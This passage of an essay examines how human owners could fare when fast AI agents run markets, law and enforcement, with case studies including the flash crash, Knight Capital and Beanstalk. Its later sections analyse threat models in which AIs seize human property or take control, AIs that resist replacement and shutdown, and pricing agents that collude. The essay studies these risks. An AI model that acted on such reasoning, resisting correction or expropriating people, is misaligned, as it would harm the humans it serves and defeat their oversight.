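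For such mergers, the Delaware Code (2025) gives minority shareholders the right to an *appraisal*, in which a court decides what their shares were worth. According to Faegre Drinker's *Responding to Appraisal Demands*, the company must notify them of this right within ten days after the merger takes effect, and they then have 20 days to demand an appraisal. In *Roam Tel*, AT&T Mobility merged with a Minnesota phone company on 15 July 2010, told the minority on 22 July, and gave them until 11 August. The judge held that shareholders should have the full 20 days to decide, unless this would harm the company.

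The weekend delay does little harm to the right to sue. Even if the notice arrives 15 minutes after the merger, a human who reads it on Monday still has 17 days to demand appraisal. The demand has to be correct, because the company need not point out every defect before the case starts, and by then it is too late to submit another. With a smaller majority, the parent could have used written consents instead. *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules that Corporations Seeking Written Consent of Stockholders* (McMillan, 2023) describes a ruling that a company seeking consents to a merger must give notice of appraisal rights twice, and that the 20 days start with the second notice.

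If the law counted in subjective time, the notice would be due by 7.14 p.m. on Friday, and the right to an appraisal would expire by 7.43. Delaware's usual three-year limit for suing over the merger and California's three-year period for unclaimed property would both run out at about 9.15 p.m. on Saturday, and the $3 million would pass to California. On Monday morning the human would own no shares, would be too late to sue, and would have to fill in a form to recover the cash.

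When the economy grows fast enough, a human shareholder can lose more by waiting a year for a court than by accepting an unfair price. If the economy doubles every month, $5 million in a typical investment becomes about $20 billion in a year. An appraisal that takes a year would award only $5 million plus interest. Delaware sets that interest at five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, so unless the discount rate had risen enormously, the award would be a tiny fraction of the $20 billion. Accepting the unfair $3 million offer on Monday and reinvesting it immediately would leave about $12 billion. The parent's directors could work this out too, and might offer even less.

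### Whose days the law counts

Measuring deadlines in calendar time would protect human owners quite well, as long as the fast agents tolerated it. Ten days' notice of a meeting would delay fast shareholders by 27 years of their time, and the 20-day appraisal period would leave a fast parent company unsure of its final bill for 55. The judge in *Roam Tel* allowed the full 20 days only where the company would not suffer, and a fast company could argue that 55 years of uncertainty is itself a harm.

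Waiting also costs money, and the cost depends more on growth than on speed. In an economy growing by 3 per cent a year, a typical investment loses less than 0.1 per cent growth to a ten-day delay. If the economy doubles every month, it loses 26 per cent. Fast agents would therefore be most eager to remove rules that make them ask before they act. An appraisal would bother them less because the merger goes ahead first and the dispute over money comes later. Slow owners might keep rights to compensation long after losing the right to be consulted.

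Firms already have several ways to avoid waiting. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder's signed waiver counts as notice, so a seller of shares could refuse to deal with anyone who wouldn't sign one. Many American states let the parties to a contract agree on a shorter limitation period. A company can also register somewhere with quicker rules. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of move, which economists call regulatory arbitrage, among the difficulties of governing AI across borders.

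The fast parties could instead take their disputes to private forums. Merchants at medieval English fairs could not wait for the royal courts, so they used piepowder courts, which often decided a case within a day or so, before the traders moved on. Private arbitration between two fast firms would not in itself harm humans, but it becomes a threat when a human can hold an asset only by agreeing to a tribunal that allows thirty minutes for a defence, or when the public courts decay because the largest firms have stopped using them.

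Faster deadlines would sometimes suit humans. If the five business days that managers have to produce company records were counted on the managers' faster clock, the human would have an answer in ten minutes. A slow owner would do best if each side's duties ran on that side's own clock, but fast legislators would have little reason to choose this arrangement.

### Laws that change overnight

A human legislature that wanted to protect slow owners would struggle to keep up. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. For example, some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so the threshold may no longer identify the models that worried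 legislators. This mismatch has appeared with AI working perhaps ten times faster than people. At k = 1,000, a bill that took two years to pass would address practices 2,000 subjective years out of date.

Legislators could let AI draft laws. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that a Brazilian city used AI to write a law in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that some American judges use AI to research and draft their opinions. Kolt expects AI agents to be subject to law in practice, to use it through contracts and lawsuits, and increasingly to write and enforce it.

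Kolt then considers how this would affect the qualities that legal philosophers have long thought law must have. Rules should be stable, but agents working at superhuman speed might change them so often that humans could not know the current law. Rules should be intelligible, but AI judges might reason in ways that no human could follow. It should be possible to obey them, but AI legislators might require precautions against more dangers than a person could count. And they should be general and public, but an AI system could keep adjusting its rules in real time. Kolt thinks such rules would stop being law and become arbitrary power.

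The argument is conceptual, and Kolt does not estimate how likely any of this is. Fast agents would need stable rules too, since they also sign leases and plan careers. But how stable a law seems depends on how fast a person experiences time. A property law that changes once every thirty subjective years would seem dependable to an em, who might see only three versions of it in a career, but for a human it would change every eleven days. Law that is stable for ems would therefore not necessarily be law that slow owners could follow.

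Enforcement could also speed up. Human officials overlook most small breaches because they lack time, whereas AI agents might detect and punish nearly all of them. Kolt worries that people who want to challenge an unjust law in court could face penalties before they get a hearing. Slow owners would be especially exposed, because a daily fine on the fast clock falls due every 86 seconds. An owner whose building broke a new safety rule on Friday evening would owe more than 2,600 fines after a weekend away.

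## What happens in markets that already outrun their owners

For about twenty years, computers have traded people's shares faster than people can follow. Around 2000, most American share trades still went through a person on an exchange floor or at a dealer's desk. By 2010, the fastest exchanges answered an order in under a thousandth of a second, and over half of the trading volume came from *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs can make more than a million trades a day. These figures come from *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech by Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Most of these programs follow fairly simple rules, so they are better evidence about fast action than about fast thought.

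### The flash crash

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that volume during the crash ran at nearly eight times its earlier rate. A program tied to volume sells nearly eight times as fast in such a market, even if the extra volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

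The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in thirteen minutes. By then, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and the contract gained 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes, which more than made up for the fall.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. levels, many of them at a penny a share or less. Most prices were back to normal by 3.08 p.m.

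The owners who lost money that afternoon were those who had left a *stop-loss order*, an instruction to sell if the price drops below a set level. Such an order is about the simplest way for an owner to delegate, but it was worse than not delegating at all, because owners who did nothing lost nothing. Schapiro put the individual investors' stop-loss orders triggered in that half hour at more than $2 billion. If each sold at 10 per cent below the day's closing price, which Schapiro offered only as an illustration, those investors lost over $200 million.

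The exchanges later cancelled trades whose prices were off by more than 60 per cent. An investor who had sold $10,000 of shares for $3,500 got them back, but one who had sold them for $4,500 did not.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse. These traders' programs tend to buy or sell the last few contracts available at one price just before the price moves, so slower traders, including professional dealers as well as the public, pay more or receive less. During the crash, the high-frequency traders also sold off their holdings when buyers were scarcest.

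In every week between the crash and Schapiro's speech that September, investors took more money out of share funds than they put in. Schapiro accepted that they may have had reasons other than the crash. But slow owners can protect themselves by leaving a fast market, as long as they have somewhere slower to put their money.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the counter the program used to detect when it had filled a customer's order, and had not tested the program again.

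When the market opened on 1 August, a signal meant for the new software started the old program, which sent orders without stopping. Knight's system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 small customer orders. It had sent 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

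Knight's shareholders had no chance to step in. The share price fell 75 per cent in two days, to $2.58, and the loss was larger than Knight's cash, as Financial Advisor reported. By the following Monday, a group of Wall Street firms had agreed to put in $400 million for 73 per cent of the company, according to Newsday. Such a deal would cut a 10 per cent stake to 2.7 per cent. The rescuers paid about $1.50 a share, so Knight shares worth $10,000 before the accident were now worth roughly $1,500. The old shareholders might have done worse without the rescue, since analysts thought bankruptcy was possible.

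Knight's machines acted quickly, but the people in charge of them thought at human speed. Managers running at k = 1,000 would have had a subjective month to find the eighth server. An economy of fast minds might have fewer accidents of this kind, though its managers would presumably use even faster machines.

### The cost of losing a race

Losses to faster traders are usually tiny. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news then raises its value to £10.01. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer before other traders can buy at the old price. If a buyer's order reaches the exchange before the cancellation, the dealer loses a penny.

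Ordinary market records leave out messages that arrive too late, so they show the winners of these races but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used London Stock Exchange records that include the failed messages. These records contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

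"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race between traders per minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. Even an em running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000) would experience that as no more than a hundredth of a second, too short to react to. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these companies, and six firms won 82 per cent of them.

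The average race was worth only about £2. But dealers who expect to lose races charge everyone slightly more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at 0.53 *basis points* (hundredths of a per cent) of all trading outside the races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 share purchase. They estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, and that a market design without them, such as one that handles orders in batches, would make trading 17 per cent cheaper. They also think ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about the races.

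That advice depends on how often an owner trades. A person who buys shares and holds them for fifty years pays the 53 pence once. If a manager at k = 1,000 traded the value of the whole fund once per subjective year, the same charge would take about 5 per cent of the fund every human year. Without returns, 7 per cent of the fund would remain after fifty years.

### Whether faster trading made small investors poorer

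Ordinary investors now pay less to trade than they did when people ran the markets. Aquilina and colleagues accept this, though most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were racing each other by millionths of a second. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* attributes the lower costs to electronic dealers, who replaced most of the traditional ones by charging investors less.

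In April 2012 the Canadian regulator began to charge for messages, which mainly affected high-frequency traders and let economists test what happens when those traders are less active. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that the fee cut the number of trades, quotes and cancellations by 30 per cent. It also widened the *spread*, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share, by 13 per cent across the market, and raised what small investors paid in spreads on their own trades by 9 per cent.

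*The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders* tracked investors in Toronto from 2006 to 2012. Small investors lost less and less on orders that trade immediately at the going price. Results were mixed for orders that wait at a fixed price, which made up 45 per cent of small investors' trading. When news arrives, faster traders can fill these waiting orders at outdated prices.

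IR Impact's *Retail investors lose most in trade with high-frequency traders, study shows* (2012) describes an analysis of one month's trading in E-mini futures. It found that 65 high-frequency firms made $23 million from other traders, and that small traders lost the most per contract. This is consistent with the Canadian result, because a small investor can lose a little to a fast trader on every deal and still pay less than a human dealer would have charged in 1990.

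The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may worsen periods of stress. Slow owners probably gain in normal times because fast firms compete for their business. That gain would disappear if those firms stopped competing or all withdrew at once, as many did in the flash crash.

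### A vote that nobody could answer

Beanstalk was a financial project on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by thousands of computers. It issued digital coins meant to be worth a dollar each. People who deposited assets with it received votes, and software carried out whatever they approved without going through a board of directors.

In April 2022 somebody submitted a proposal to a project that would transfer its depositors' assets to the proposer. The proposal was public for about a day, during which the proposer had too few votes to pass it. The proposer then borrowed about a billion dollars, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal under an emergency rule, collected the assets and repaid the loan. These steps all happened in a single transaction, which the ledger recorded within seconds. The project lost about $180 million.

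The day's notice did not help the other holders, because the deciding votes appeared in the same transaction that took the assets. Notice protects slow owners only if they still have time to act once they can see who is going to win. A compulsory delay between the vote and its execution, which some similar projects already had, would have given the holders that time.

Delaware's record dates would also have blocked the scheme, because votes bought on the day of a meeting do not count there. But a Delaware majority can avoid the meeting by signing written consents, so company law is not always slower than Beanstalk was. The greater difference is that a cheated shareholder can ask a judge to undo a merger, while Beanstalk's depositors faced an anonymous opponent and no official could reverse an entry in the ledger.

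### AI agents that buy and bargain

AI agents have started to deal with other AI agents on people's behalf. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to test how well they do this. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or building contractor that met all the customer's requirements, at the lowest price it could. Agents for the businesses answered questions and sent offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

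The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors, where it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage. The order in which a search listed the businesses had little effect on the best models, so the bias came from the timing of the offers.

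These ratios measure how often the first offer won, not how much better a later offer would have to be to beat it. A customer who takes the first of three equally good offers loses nothing. But other results from the same market suggest that the habit of taking the first offer hurt customers. When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. It should have risen, because customers had more deals to choose from. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

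The models are now more than a year old, and none of the agents could learn from earlier purchases. A developer could also tell an agent to wait for five offers before choosing. Where the habit of taking the first offer persists, it hurts slow owners more as sellers than as buyers. A human landlord who answers enquiries in the evening would lose tenants to a more expensive flat whose agent answers in a second. The landlord could solve this by using an agent too.

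An agent must also bargain well. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues that found "large disparities" in the deals that different AI agents got. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite the same work as preliminary evidence that people with more capable agents get better terms. Tomašev and Franklin's team also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents strike bargains as often as trading programs now buy and sell shares. A small disadvantage would then add up quickly. An owner whose agent gave away 0.1 per cent of the owner's wealth in each of ten deals a day would have less than 3 per cent left after a year.

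But an owner's agent need not share the owner's weaknesses. Hadfield and Koh point out that people have long gained by sending a negotiator who is less eager to settle than they are, and that an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human negotiator's. If both sides do this, their agents may be too stubborn to reach deals that would have benefited everyone.

Fast agents can also learn not to compete with each other. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing programs settled on prices above the competitive level, and cite real-world evidence of the same thing at German petrol stations after 2017. A human on a fixed income would pay those prices without having any part in setting them.

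Companies already offer shopping agents to the public. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses websites by typing, clicking and scrolling as a person would. On the sellers' side, Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie answer customers' questions. When Bansal and colleagues wrote later that year, companies were still designing such agents to deal with people and ordinary websites rather than with other agents.

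If a shopping agent spent $20,000 a year and its habit of taking early offers made purchases 5 per cent more expensive, its user would lose $1,000 a year, perhaps without noticing. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of the most important transactions. Google has developed a payment system with Mastercard, PayPal and others in which agents' purchases rely on digitally signed mandates. These should make it easier to settle later what the user had agreed to.

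### Why some losses were tiny and others total

Slow owners lost the least in the fastest of these cases. London's races lasted millionths of a second and cost other investors about 0.005 per cent of each trade. Knight's accident lasted 45 minutes and cost its shareholders about 85 per cent of their shares' value, measured at the price the rescuers paid. Beanstalk's holders had a day's notice and lost the whole pool.

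The size of the loss depended mainly on how much an owner could lose in a single step. In a London race, the winner gets only the shares that a slower trader has offered, at the price that trader named. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Beanstalk's rules let a single vote dispose of everything the protocol held. A slow owner can therefore tolerate very fast counterparties if the rules keep each loss small, although at k = 1,000 even small losses would need to be rare.

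People also remained in charge of the markets. Exchange officials decided which flash crash trades to cancel, and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares within months. More than fourteen months after its accident, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to a record kept by NYU. At k = 1,000, that delay would last about 1,200 subjective years, and the firm, its managers and the rule they had broken might all be gone by then.

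Trading programs could not amend company law, replace the judges or move the share register to another country. Their owners could lobby, and Aquilina and colleagues note that the few firms that profit from races have good reason to defend the present rules. But the owners had to lobby human officials at human speed. These markets are therefore much better evidence for premise 4, that slow owners often cannot respond in time, than for premise 2, that law and politics would change at the pace of the fast agents.

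## Whether fast agents would have reason to respect slow owners

Stock markets move fast, but humans still make and enforce the laws that govern them. If fast agents also took over lawmaking and enforcement, slow owners would keep their property only as long as the agents had reasons to let them. Several writers think the agents would have strong reasons, though they disagree about what these are.

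### Fear of being next

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that what keeps short people from killing all the tall ones could also keep uploads, his word at the time for ems, from attacking humans. Short people could probably win such a revolt, but the killers might turn on blond people a week later, and nobody knows where it would stop. Many short people also have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and free people, so Hanson advised letting uploads work among humans and borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions.

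In a later blog post, *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson applied this to any small group that everyone else could agree to rob, such as retirees or the idle rich. Organising the robbery takes resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once the robbers have learned to work together, they can rob another small group more easily, and each of them has to worry about being in that group. Victims who are well integrated into society can also hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, or suggest a different group to rob.

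Slow owners would lose some of this protection. At k = 1,000, a conspiracy that takes a month of the agents' time to organise takes 43 minutes of human time, so humans would not hear about it early. They would have to rely on other fast agents to object for reasons of their own.

Hanson accepts much of the case against slow owners. Fast agents may make most of the decisions (premise 1), and law may change at their pace (premise 2). But if they keep their own savings under the same law as humans, they will try to change that law in ways that leave savings safe, so each unit of change should carry less risk than in premise 3. Humans may still be too slow to notice a threat (premise 4), but fast owners with the same rights would notice it for them. Shared law would then make up for human slowness, contrary to premise 5.

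A simple calculation shows how much fear this requires. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and the fast agents seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Suppose also that the precedent gives each agent a chance q of losing everything later, and that nervous agents work and invest less, which reduces the value of all wealth by a fraction d. On average, the seizure pays only if

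(1 − q) × (1 − d) > 1 − s

If output does not fall, the agents gain from seizing human property only when their chance of having their own seized next is smaller than the human share of wealth. In the earlier example of owners who grow richer but fall behind, the human share is 6 per cent, so a 6 per cent chance of being next is enough to deter the agents. The risk is a much weaker deterrent when humans hold 90 per cent. Even if each agent had a 50 per cent chance of being next and output halved, it would still expect to end up two and a half times as rich.

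By this reasoning, humans are safest once they own little. They are in most danger early on, when fast agents are powerful enough to take human property but humans still own most of the economy, as they would at the start of Hanson's em era.

### Fear of becoming useless

Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about AI agents, using Alaska as an analogy. The non-federal property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else would then fear for their own property and stop investing.

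In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan put to Assadi the obvious objection that Alaskans work and are in much the same position as other Americans, while retired humans in an AI economy would produce nothing. The agents who still did useful work could agree to rob only those who did none, and feel quite safe themselves.

Assadi replied that the agents will become useless too. The weakest AIs may have jobs today, but one day better AIs will replace them. They will then have only their savings, like the humans. A rule that takes property from those who don't work is bad for anyone who might one day stop working. Assadi thinks changing fashions could put some AIs out of work even if science ran out of discoveries.

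Property rights can protect humans only if the AIs own something too. Assadi would therefore give AIs wages, contracts and property once they have goals that persist from one task to the next, which current models lack. Humans would no longer own the AIs, but could still own land, shares and chipmakers. As later AIs drifted from the values of the first ones, human safety would gradually come to depend on property rather than the AIs' good will.

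An agent worries more about obsolescence if it expects it sooner in its own subjective time. Suppose agents value a benefit 1 per cent less for each subjective year they have to wait. An agent that expects to become obsolete in 20 subjective years would value the savings it will have then at 82 per cent of their full value, compared with 8 per cent for an agent that expects to last 250 subjective years.

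GPT-6 Astra's maker deprecated it after less than three months. At k = 1,000, three months is about 250 subjective years, so faster thinking would weaken Assadi's argument if new models kept arriving at today's pace. It would strengthen the argument only if AI progress sped up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress might fit into a decade, but that is a tenfold speed-up, far less than a thousandfold.

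Filan also asked about AIs that never become obsolete, perhaps because their makers can keep upgrading them. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, for instance as emulations. Filan thought upgrades would be easier for minds designed to take them.

Assadi suggested that a seizure of human property could cause something like a general strike among weaker AIs. Suppose these AIs do 40 per cent of the work, while the best AIs do the other 60 per cent and have nothing to fear. If fear made the weaker AIs produce a fifth less, total output would fall by 8 per cent. If humans owned only 5 per cent of the wealth, the best AIs would lose more from the seizure than they gained. If the weaker AIs produced only a twentieth less, output would fall by 2 per cent and the best AIs would gain from it.

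The best AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan pointed out that Americans have no such motive to conquer Alaska, since doing so would not give them more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own machines. Small, cheap models may also remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the best AIs would have to build more of them after the robbery.

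Assadi's best historical evidence for the cost of seizures is War Communism, under which industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. In the formula above, a lasting fall of 80 per cent would make it unprofitable to seize anything less than 80 per cent of all wealth, even if nobody feared being next. But the Bolsheviks seized property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Taking shares from retired humans who do neither would frighten producers only if they saw themselves as next, so the Russian collapse is weak evidence of how large d would be.

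### Gains from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein base their argument on what humans and AIs could sell each other. They use game theory to argue that current law traps humans and advanced AIs in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

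If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI expects this and has reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise never to switch it off would not be credible, and a treaty would be unenforceable because there might be nobody left to sue after a breach.

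Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides a little better off. Over time, the expected profits from trade would grow much larger than the expected gains from a war that ended it. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it.

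This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that to remain true for longer than many people think, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing machines and could inspect a cooling system in six minutes. Doing the inspection would cost it $100 in lost design work. If a human takes an hour and charges $30, the AI saves $70 by hiring the human, even though it is ten times faster.

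The saving disappears if the AI can copy itself cheaply. If hardware for another copy costs $5 an hour, the copy can do the inspection for 50 cents. As in Hanson's em economy, humans would then have little labour to sell. They could still rent out land or computers, but an agent who wants to use a computer may be as willing to take it as to rent it.

Speed also makes trade with humans less valuable to an agent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a permanent income is worth about a hundred years of payments, so trade that brings in $1 million a year is worth about $100 million to a human. An agent at k = 1,000 that applies the same rate to subjective years would value that trade at only about $100,000, because a hundred subjective years pass in about five calendar weeks. It would give up the trade to steal anything worth more than $100,000, unless the trade grew quickly or the theft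 had other drawbacks.

Assadi's argument depends on what AIs fear from one another and does not require them to want anything from humans. It therefore applies better to retired owners than Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade does. The trade argument is more useful for explaining the transition, while humans still do work that AIs need.

### Whether fast agents could protect only each other

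In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply to the shared-law argument. They doubt that there will be many competing AIs, because one might gain control of the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They argue that even if there were many and they needed property law, two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

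If one AI robbed humans, other AIs might not conclude that it would rob them too, just as a person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from neighbours. The chance q of being next in the formula would then be close to zero, and robbing humans would be profitable however little they owned.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better ways of trusting each other. The AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are honest, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not join such arrangements, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

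Assadi's essay considers three rules that fast agents might adopt in place of the present one. They could recognise property only for a single supreme AI, only for AIs that are exceptionally good at cooperating, or for all AIs and no humans. Assadi accepts that a single AI that could do everything itself would have no reason to keep the law, and thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the runaway software progress that might produce one. Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or something similar would be about 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs got property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

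On cooperation, Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so reading another AI's mind may prove little. One side could also hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. As long as AIs have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, a record of robbing humans would count against them. How long they will have to do so is an open question. If AIs could reliably read each other's minds, one could rob humans and then prove that it would never rob another AI, so fear of setting a precedent would no longer restrain it.

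The comparison with hens may also be wrong, because humans can understand offers, contracts and ownership. Katja Grace, whom Assadi cites, argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't explain an offer to them. If people could, ants might earn a living by cleaning the insides of pipes. An ice cream seller on a beach may never understand Amazon's legal structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take the ice cream, because both started out under the same law.

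Filan was not fully persuaded, because animals understand well enough that they do not want to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals do not respect such a rule among themselves, and that AIs, unlike most people who eat meat, will know that more capable minds are coming after them. Filan noted that people who work on the dangers of AI also know this, and most of them are not vegetarian. This is weak evidence, since nobody thinks a future AI will decide how to treat people based on what they eat, but it suggests that those who expect to be overtaken do not automatically become kinder to those below them.

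Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board. Almost anyone would predict that the mice would lose control, though nobody could predict when the city's humans would take over or what government they would set up. To Yudkowsky and Soares, human ownership of an economy run by far more capable minds looks similarly unstable.

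Bryan Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, compares humans with shareholders. Shareholders seldom work in the firms they own and may know little about them, but nobody thinks the staff dominate the shareholders. He adds that if subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's wealth, people would call them rich and powerful rather than marginal.

Slow owners would differ from both the mice and the shareholders. The mice have never understood that they own anything, and no human in the city expects to become a mouse. Shareholders can rely on police and judges of their own species who work at their own speed. Slow owners would understand their rights, as shareholders do, but they would depend on faster agents to enforce them, as the mice depend on humans.

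In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen goes further and argues that property rights are just entries in government databases, which last only while somebody powerful enforces them. Many AIs might uphold each other's claims, but humans would not be parties to that agreement. Even an AI that formally respected human property could persuade the owners to sign it away. Speed would make this easier, because during an hour-long call with a human, an agent at k = 1,000 has six subjective weeks to plan what to say.

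Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, answered in the comments that AIs might keep doing roughly what their written specifications require, such as serving users and obeying the law. The future economy could then grow out of the present one. The rich people who run AI companies would want to keep the current order, and nobody would have time to replace it. But only humans would be short of time, because agents at k = 1,000 would have a thousand subjective years in every human year to design a replacement.

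### How clear the line is

A robbery sets a frightening precedent only if others cannot tell where the robbing will stop. If an obvious boundary separates the robbers from their victims, and no similar boundary divides the robbers, they can treat the robbery as a special case. Separate laws for humans and AIs would draw such a boundary in advance, and so would separate share registries.

A difference in speed could also mark whose property is protected and whose is not. If humans ran at k = 1 and every machine mind at k = 1,000, the fast minds could agree to stop protecting the slow ones, and each fast mind would know that it was safe from the same treatment. But Hanson expects ems to run at a wide range of speeds, with some retired ems running slower than humans. An em at k = 1,000 that helped to rob everyone below k = 10 might reasonably wonder when ems at k = 1,000,000 would rob it too.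 Humans would therefore benefit from an economy with many intermediate speeds, and from firms in which humans and several kinds of machines own shares together.

Assadi thinks a line between AIs and humans is more likely if humans deny AIs any rights. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, even though owners and slaves had lived side by side. After Haiti's revolution, the country's first emperor ordered the killing of the French who remained.

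### Whether the restraint is peculiar to humans

Retirees today have children, friends and sympathetic voters, so their safety is poor evidence that fear of precedent would work on its own. Some of Hanson's readers have therefore asked which restraints would apply to any agents. The difficulty of plotting should, because it doesn't depend on kindness. Anyone who wants to turn the majority against a minority has to recruit allies, and each person approached risks punishment even for keeping quiet, so they have good reason to ignore the plot or expose it. Larger plots are more dangerous to the law but also easier to detect.

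Compassion and conformity may be different. A better test of how far law works without them is the treatment of people whom few would mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. These people seem to do worse than others but much better than they would without law. Old endowments, whose founders could no longer speak for them, have a mixed record, which is consistent with this.

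Assadi offers a reason to think property does not depend on human instincts. Hunter-gatherers usually have to share their kills, and a skilled hunter who refuses may be ridiculed, then exiled, and eventually murdered. If people lived without strong property rights for most of their history, then modern societies must keep these rights because they are useful, and other kinds of minds could find them useful too. This supports the claim that AIs would have property law, but it does not show that they would include humans in it.

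In a short assessment at Econlib, Caplan expects humans to stay in charge if AIs have the psychology of robots, but thinks ems with ordinary human psychology would probably do terrible things to humans. He also thinks Hanson describes the wrong ems, because employers would choose to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If Caplan is right about whom employers would copy, ems would pose little threat even at k = 1,000, although such obedient workers would also rob humans if an employer told them to.

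Filan raised the possibility that human property could be at risk even if most AIs were not inclined to take it, because one successful theft would make theft more attractive to the others. If each of a hundred independent AIs had a 0.5 per cent chance of ever trying, the chance that at least one would try is 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police each other. If they stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.5 per cent with a hundred AIs and about 5 per cent with a thousand. The policing AIs would need to be independent of the thieves, and copies of a single model might not be.

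### Punishments that arrive too late

Policing works partly through fear of punishment, and an agent's speed affects how much a future punishment matters to it. The table shows how much weight an agent gives to a punishment that is certain to come, if the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent per subjective year.

| Delay in human time | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |
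| One month | 99% | 92% | 44% |
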